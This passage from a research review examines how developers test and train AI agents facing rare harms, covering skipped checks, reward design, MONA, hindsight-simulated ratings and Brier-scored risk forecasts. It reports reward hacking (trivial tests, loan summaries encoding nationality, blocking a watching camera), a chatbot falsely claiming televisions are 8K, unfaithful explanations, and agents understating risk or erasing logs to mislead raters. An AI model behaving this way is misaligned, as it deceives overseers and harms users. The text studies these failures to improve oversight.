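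The models' explanations were a poor guide to how they made decisions. Nearly all the explanations described weighing costs against benefits. In cases where Sonnet 4.6 had skipped the evidence, Tafveez raised the stated chance of a problem to 70% and asked again. The model mentioned the higher figure in more than 90% of its new explanations but changed its decision in only 30% of cases. A reviewer who scored the written reasoning instead of the evidence gathered would have thought the model was more sensitive to risk than it was.

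Models also differ in what they do when they look for evidence and can't find it. Lin and colleagues made one decisive record unavailable to three of their model and harness combinations in 43 single-action cases. The agents acted less often but still went ahead in about half of the runs. Oddly, they acted in only 14% to 23% of runs when the requester assured them that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory, perhaps because the assurance drew attention to the gap. A general warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference.

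### When skipping a check is reasonable

If some checks aren't worth doing, an agent that skips one may have made a good decision, and a test that fails it for breaking a rule measures obedience rather than judgement. The agent that read the backup log was right to delete without a further check, but it would have broken a rule that required it to test every backup first.

This objection is weak in the airline's case. If 1% of customers misstate their booking date and each wrong refund costs $300, a lookup saves $3 on average and takes the agent a single tool call. The 1% would also rise if agents believed anyone who claimed to have booked that morning, because dishonest customers would learn to say so. The lookups may therefore be part of the reason most customers are honest, even though most lookups find nothing wrong.

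It has more force when checks are slow, expensive or unreliable. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) works out when an agent should act, decline to act or check first. Checking isn't worthwhile if a mistake would do little harm. An imperfect check can also be pointless when a mistake would do great harm. Suppose an agent's information has a 10% chance of being wrong, a check gives the right answer 90% of the time, a wrong action loses 10,000 units and declining loses 100. After a reassuring check, the information still has a 1.2% chance of being wrong, so acting has an expected loss of about 122. That is more than the 100 lost by declining, so the agent should decline whatever the check shows, just as the X-ray in Baron and Hershey's cancer story couldn't change the decision.

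The value of checking also varies between users of the same system. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) compares the losses a verifier prevents by rejecting faulty work with the cost of running it and any change in the number of verified successes. A verifier that slightly reduces the number of successes could be worth running at a bank but not for someone sorting holiday photos.

Rules can also be too lenient. When Claude sent a false murder tip to the Philadelphia police, its instructions didn't forbid submitting forms, so a score based only on those instructions could have passed the run. Adding rules has a drawback too. Mohammadi added one requiring the support agent to call its tools in a set order. It caught all 50 faults of a kind that the original rules had missed, but it also flagged 27 of the 47 runs by the Qwen agent that the original rules had passed.

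A further weakness is that a trajectory shows what information an agent obtained but not whether the agent used it. An agent could look up every booking date, ignore them all and still pass whenever the customer was honest. If developers rewarded individual steps on this basis, an agent might learn to look things up only to earn the reward.

A tester can expose this by changing the hidden fact and running the task again. When Lin and colleagues altered a record so that it contradicted the requested action, agents became 55 to 70 percentage points less likely to act, so the evidence often affected their behaviour. A tester could repeat the cancellation with a customer who booked last week but still claims to have booked that morning. An agent that cancels both times was relying on the customer's honesty, whether or not it looked up the date. Whether that was a bad decision depends on how often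 customers get the date wrong and how much a wrong refund costs, both of which the tester can estimate before the next run.

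## Training on outcomes, on approval and on stated probabilities

A developer who can tell a justified deletion from a lucky one still has to decide what to reward in training, and that choice affects what the agent learns about rare harms. The reward could depend on the result, on whether an overseer approved of the action beforehand, or on how accurately the agent forecast the risk.

### Rewarding the result

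Skipping a backup check usually does no harm, so 99 of every 100 updates make skipping more likely. With a plain policy gradient, the one update after harm occurs is large enough to outweigh the other 99.

Some popular algorithms discard that difference in size. GRPO, which many developers use to train language models, runs the model several times on the same task. It subtracts the group's average reward from each run's reward, then divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Suppose that on every folder four runs skip the check and four perform it.

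| Folder | Reward for skipping | Reward for checking | Credit for skipping | Credit for checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skipping does no harm (99%) | 10 | 0 | +1 | −1 |
| Skipping destroys someone's work (1%) | −4,990 | 0 | −1 | +1 |

After the division, a loss of 4,990 counts no more than a saving of 10. Skipping gets an average credit of +0.98, so the agent learns to skip even though skipping is 40 units worse on average. More training data won't correct this. Without the division, the average credit would be −20, which at least has the right sign.

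When groups are small, a rare action that succeeds by luck can also get too much credit. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which seven of eight runs take action A and six of those succeed, while the eighth run takes action B and succeeds. B looks better, with a success rate of 100% against A's 86%, but it was tried only once. The paper's method pulls averages based on few runs towards the group's overall average, and gives a comparison less weight if runs that took the same action ended very differently. Together, these adjustments cut B's credit in the example by more than 90%. Compared with the algorithm it modifies, the method raised a small model's success rate on two benchmarks by 5.2 and 7.3 percentage points, and a larger model's by 1.1 and 2.3.

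It would not help with the folders in the table. All four skips earn the same reward there, and so do all four checks, so the comparison looks perfectly reliable.

### Right answers from wrong steps

Researchers have mostly studied lucky success in mathematics, where a model can reach the right answer by faulty reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared training on final answers with training on the steps that lead to them, using school-level problems. A model trained only on final answers got 16.6% of the problems wrong, and a model trained to imitate human solutions got 14.8% wrong. But when people read the solutions with correct final answers, they found a mistaken step in 12.4% of the first model's and 4.4% of the second's. These figures are imprecise because the readers often disagreed. If both readers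 had to see a mistake, the rates were 2.1% and 0.6%.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) then paid people to label about 800,000 individual solution steps for *Let's Verify Step by Step*, and trained a model to predict the labels. Of many solutions to each problem, the one this model rated highest was correct for 78.2% of a set of harder competition problems. On questions from recent science and mathematics exams, it scored 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a model trained on final answers. The researchers used these models only to pick among solutions that another model had written, not as a reward for training that other model.

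More recent work has tracked lucky answers during training. Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *FAPO*, used a model to judge the reasoning behind three other models' correct answers and found it flawed in 20% to 40% of cases. As they trained one model on final answers, its accuracy rose steadily, but the share of its correct answers with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%. In an example from *ContextRL* (2026), a model looking at a picture of two magnets misread two facing south poles as a north pole facing a south pole and concluded that the magnets attract. It still chose the right option, so an outcome reward would have reinforced the misreading.

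The reward may also directly encourage guessing. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) suggests, but does not claim to show, that models learn to guess an answer and then verify it because this never earns less reward than giving up. For coding agents, *SWE-TRACE* (2026) points out that a reward for passing tests is the same for every successful run, whether the agent found the fault efficiently or took redundant steps and produced a badly designed fix.

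However, lucky answers are useful early in training. When Ding and colleagues counted flawed correct answers as failures, the model improved more slowly at first but ended up better. To fix the slow start, they scored a sound correct answer 1, a flawed correct answer 0 and a wrong answer −1, and compared each score with the average for its group of answers. Suppose a weak model gives one sound answer, one flawed one and six wrong ones. The average is −0.625, so the flawed answer is above average and training encourages it. Once the model gives five sound answers, one flawed one and two wrong ones, the average is 0.375 and training discourages the same flawed answer.

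This scheme could also work for deletions, if a judge marked unjustified ones as flawed. Once most runs were careful and ended well, an unchecked deletion that did no harm would score below average. The agent would then learn from the 99 harmless unchecked deletions as well as from the one that destroyed someone's work.

When training rewards individual reasoning steps, the results depend heavily on the judge that scores them. *VeriGate* (2026) notes that step-level rewards usually come from a learned model, which can be biased and can be exploited by the model in training, whereas an automatic check of the final answer is harder to fool. Judging steps can also produce new faults. *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) scored reasoning against a rubric and cut unexplained jumps to the right answer from 175 to 50, but another kind of flaw rose from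 67 to 118, apparently because the model wrote more detailed solutions.

Outcome rewards can teach careful checking if careless work reliably leads to bad results. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained models to judge whether a solution was correct and rewarded only the final verdict. A model that examines the steps properly is more likely to give the right verdict, so the reward can strengthen that habit. But this reasoning applies only when the steps determine the outcome, and skipping a backup check rarely changes the outcome.

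### Approval before the result is known

An overseer who judges an action beforehand can't be swayed by how it turned out. Suppose the overseer knows that skipping the check carries a 1% risk of losing 5,000 units. They would give every skip a reward of 10 − 50 = −40, whether or not anyone lost files, and the agent could learn from a single run that skipping is a bad choice.

*MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a training method along these lines, though for a different purpose. The method is meant to prevent reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way its designers wouldn't want, and particularly hacks that take several steps. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an early action with rewards that arrive later, so an agent can learn to set up a hack in one step and collect the reward in a later one. Under MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic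 Approval), each action earns only the reward for its own step. That reward can include an overseer's forecast of how useful the action will be later. The agent can still learn to plan ahead, but only in ways that make sense to the overseer.

They tested it in three settings:

- **Writing tests and code.** A language model wrote tests for a programming problem, then code that had to pass them. Ordinary training taught it to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second step easy. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests but wrote better code, as measured by tests it hadn't seen.
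- **Judging loans.** A model summarised an application without the applicant's nationality, then decided from the summary alone. The data were rigged so that nationality predicted the right decision perfectly. Ordinary training taught the model to hide nationality in the tone of the summary. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favourably and questioned the same figures when the applicant was English. With MONA, the model did about as well as anyone could without knowing the nationality.
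- **Pushing boxes.** In a simple grid world, an agent had to push one box into a hole while a camera watched. Ordinary training taught it to block the camera and push in two.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) uses data released by the original team to report results for a neural-network version of the box task. After ordinary training, the agent cheated in 91.5% of runs. With MONA, it cheated in none and did the task as intended 99.9% of the time.

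With this protection, an agent can hardly learn a good action that its overseer thinks is a mistake. One example is move 37 in the Go program AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol in 2016, which experts first took for a blunder and later recognised as brilliant. Because of this drawback, Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, whose errors they thought developers could still detect and correct. MONA also doesn't prevent cheating within one step, such as writing code that only returns the answers the tests expect.

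The overseers in the box task had perfect foresight, which real ones lack. Heath replaced them with models trained to predict whether the agent would do the task properly or cheat. In the best of these runs, the agent never cheated but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time. Much of that shortfall may come from very short training, at most about 3,000 steps compared with roughly a million in the original, so the result is weak evidence of how good learned approval could become.

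For rare harms, the main weakness is that the agent's judgement of risk can only be as good as the overseer's. An overseer who believes the risk is 0.1% would reward each skip with 10 − 5 = +5. The agent would then learn to skip the check, and it would keep doing so however many folders were destroyed, unless the overseer heard about them.

### Raters who see the consequences

An overseer can also be wrong because the agent has misled them. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, studied this with a shopping chatbot. A customer might want a television with 8K resolution when none of the three on offer has it. If the customer rates the chat straight away, the chatbot can earn a better rating by claiming that two of them do. As the researchers trained a chatbot on such ratings, simulated customers became more satisfied but got less value from their purchases.

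Their alternative, Reinforcement Learning from Hindsight Simulation, shows the rater a simulated consequence before asking for a rating. The customer buys the television, discovers its resolution, and then rates the chat. When raters forecast the consequence themselves, the chatbot can mislead them because they rely on beliefs it has just shaped. The simulated consequence comes from a separate world model that doesn't receive the chatbot's statements as input, so falsely claiming that the television is 8K doesn't make it 8K in the simulation. The simulation may contain errors, but the chatbot can't influence them.

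Liang and colleagues trained the chatbots with a language model as the rater, then tested them on 200 people. Utility in the table was −1 for buying a product that didn't meet the customer's requirement, 0 for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying the cheapest suitable product.

| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after a simulated consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
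| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on returned purchases | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally happy with both chatbots until they learned what they had bought. The scenarios were simple and the models were small, but the differences were large.

Farquhar and colleagues warn against letting approval depend on consequences. They tested this in the loan task by having a fixed copy of the model finish each run and rewarding the summary according to the resulting decision. The summaries again began to signal nationality through their tone, and the copy picked up the signal. This is compatible with the shopping chatbot result because the two agents could influence different things. The chatbot could change what the customer believed but not the features of a television, so consequences were the safer evidence.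 The loan summary could influence the decision that produced the consequence, so rewarding consequences brought the signalling back. A file-deleting agent could exploit either kind of rater. It could falsely tell a rater who doesn't see the consequences that a backup exists, or erase the log that would reveal a loss to a rater who judges by consequences.

Neither experiment tested how raters cope with luck. A television either has 8K resolution or doesn't, so the customer can learn all they need to know from a single consequence. A rater shown one simulated result of an unchecked deletion would see a harmless one 99 times in 100, and would probably approve. Showing the rater a thousand simulated deletions, with about ten losses among them, would avoid this, provided that whoever built the simulator had a good estimate of the 1% risk of loss.

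### Scoring a stated risk

Suppose the agent must state the probability of harm before each deletion, and a program scores the estimate once the result is known. A common measure is the Brier score, introduced in weather forecasting in 1950. Lower scores are better, and the score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the result, with harm counted as 1 and no harm as 0.

If the true probability of harm is *p* and the agent states *q*, its average score is:

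*p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² = (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*)

The last term is due to chance, and the agent can't change it by stating a different number. The term before it is smallest when *q* equals *p*, so the agent does best by stating the true probability. Statisticians call such a scoring rule proper. Many natural-looking rules are not proper. If the program used the size of the difference instead of its square, the agent would do best by stating 0% for every risk below 50%.

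The next table gives the scores when the true risk is 2%.

| Stated risk | Score if no harm occurs (98%) | Score if harm occurs (2%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 1 | 0.0200 |
| 2% | 0.0004 | 0.9604 | 0.0196 |
| 10% | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.0260 |

When the true risk of harm is 2%, stating 2% gives the best score on average, but the advantage over stating 0% is only 0.0004, and the agent that states 0% scores better in the 98 cases out of 100 that end without harm. Of two fixed forecasts, the one closer to the observed rate of harm gets the better total score, so an agent that always states 2% beats one that always states 0% only if more than 1% of cases end in harm. There is a 36% chance that none of the first 50 cases ends in harm, which would leave the overconfident agent ahead.

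The file-deleting agent needs even more cases, because it has to tell a 1% risk from a 0.1% risk. If the true risk is 1%, an agent that states 0.1% would outscore one that states 1% in 37% of runs of 100 unchecked deletions and 12% of runs of 500. Proper scoring removes the incentive to misstate a risk, but it can't add information that the results lack. Developers can get more information from each run by also scoring forecasts of more common events. For example, the agent could state the probability that a backup is missing, which might be 5%, and each check for a backup would give a result to score.

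Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, trained a language model to answer questions and state its confidence. The reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier score of the stated confidence. If an answer has probability *p* of being correct and the model states *p* as its confidence, its average reward is *p* − *p*(1 − *p*) = *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and reporting its true confidence.

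Other proper rules can fail when combined with correctness in this way. With a logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right would earn an average of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. The model would do better by giving a deliberately wrong answer with a stated confidence of 0%, which would earn 0.

They measured calibration by grouping answers by stated confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy. On questions that required combining several passages, some of which were missing, this error was 0.37 after ordinary training and 0.03 with the new reward, while accuracy was almost the same (63.0% and 62.1%). Asking the ordinarily trained model to reason about its uncertainty lowered its error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward. On six unfamiliar sets of questions, the error was 0.21 with the new reward, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training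 and 0.40 before any training. An error of 0.21 is still too large for an agent to judge whether a risk is above or below 0.2%. The model also often got its training questions wrong, so it had far more failures to learn from than a 1% harm would provide.

### Why a calibrated agent can still be reckless

A forecast can be accurate without affecting what the agent does. An agent could correctly state a 1% risk before every deletion, skip the check anyway, and earn an excellent Brier score while losing an average of 40 units each time. To avoid that loss, it would also have to compare its estimate with the break-even point of 0.2% and run the check when the estimate is higher.

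If training scores only the forecast, it can favour harm. An agent gets the best possible score if it deletes something it knows to be irreplaceable and states a 100% chance of loss. Damani and colleagues warn of the same problem in earlier methods that rewarded only calibration, where a model could give a wrong answer on purpose and state zero confidence in it.

A well-calibrated agent can also be unable to distinguish safe cases from dangerous ones. Suppose a fifth of folders carry a 5% risk and the rest carry none. An agent that states 1% for every folder is perfectly calibrated, but it would check four safe folders for each risky one. An agent that could tell them apart would have a slightly better average Brier score (0.0095 instead of 0.0099) and would need only a fifth as many checks.

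### Combining the signals

Several of these methods combine two signals. Ding and colleagues add a penalty for flawed reasoning to an outcome reward, and Damani and colleagues add a score for stated confidence. Farquhar and colleagues let agents in the box task learn from rewards several steps ahead as well as from approval. This tended to improve performance, especially when the overseer's forecasts were poor, but also made cheating more common.

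In *Prospective Hindsight* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026), the model acts and then, before seeing the result, predicts success or failure or says that it is unsure. Runs with wrong predictions count for more in training, twice as much in the standard version. On science questions, the best setting for calibration cut the failure rate among predicted successes from 34.2% to 20.9%, and average accuracy rose from 63.0% to 65.7%. Giving extra weight to random runs instead left the failure rate at 33.3%, and giving extra weight to all failures lowered it to 25.0%, so choosing the wrongly predicted runs seems to have mattered.

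This could work badly when surprises come from luck. If an agent expects a reckless action to fail but it succeeds by chance, the method doubles the reinforcement. Zhang and colleagues regard such a run as a sign that the model is more capable than it predicted, which is plausible for a science question but less plausible for a gamble. The three possible predictions are also too coarse for rare harms, since an agent would sensibly predict success whether the risk was 0.1% or 1%.

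None of these experiments trained an agent on harms as rare as 1%, where combining signals can reward the agent for understating the risk. Suppose the overseer approves any deletion with a stated risk below 0.2%, and the reward is the time saved plus a bonus for a good Brier score. An agent that knows the risk is 1% could state just under 0.2%, get approval and save 10 units. Its average Brier score would worsen by only 0.008², or 0.000064. For honesty to earn the higher reward, the developer would have to value each whole point of Brier score at more than 156,000 units.

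Subtracting actual losses from the reward would, on average, remove the advantage of lying, but the agent would again have to learn this from rare losses. The developer could instead reward the agent for the forecast alone and have a separate program decide whether a check is needed. The agent would then gain nothing by understating the risk, as long as it didn't also earn a reward for finishing sooner.
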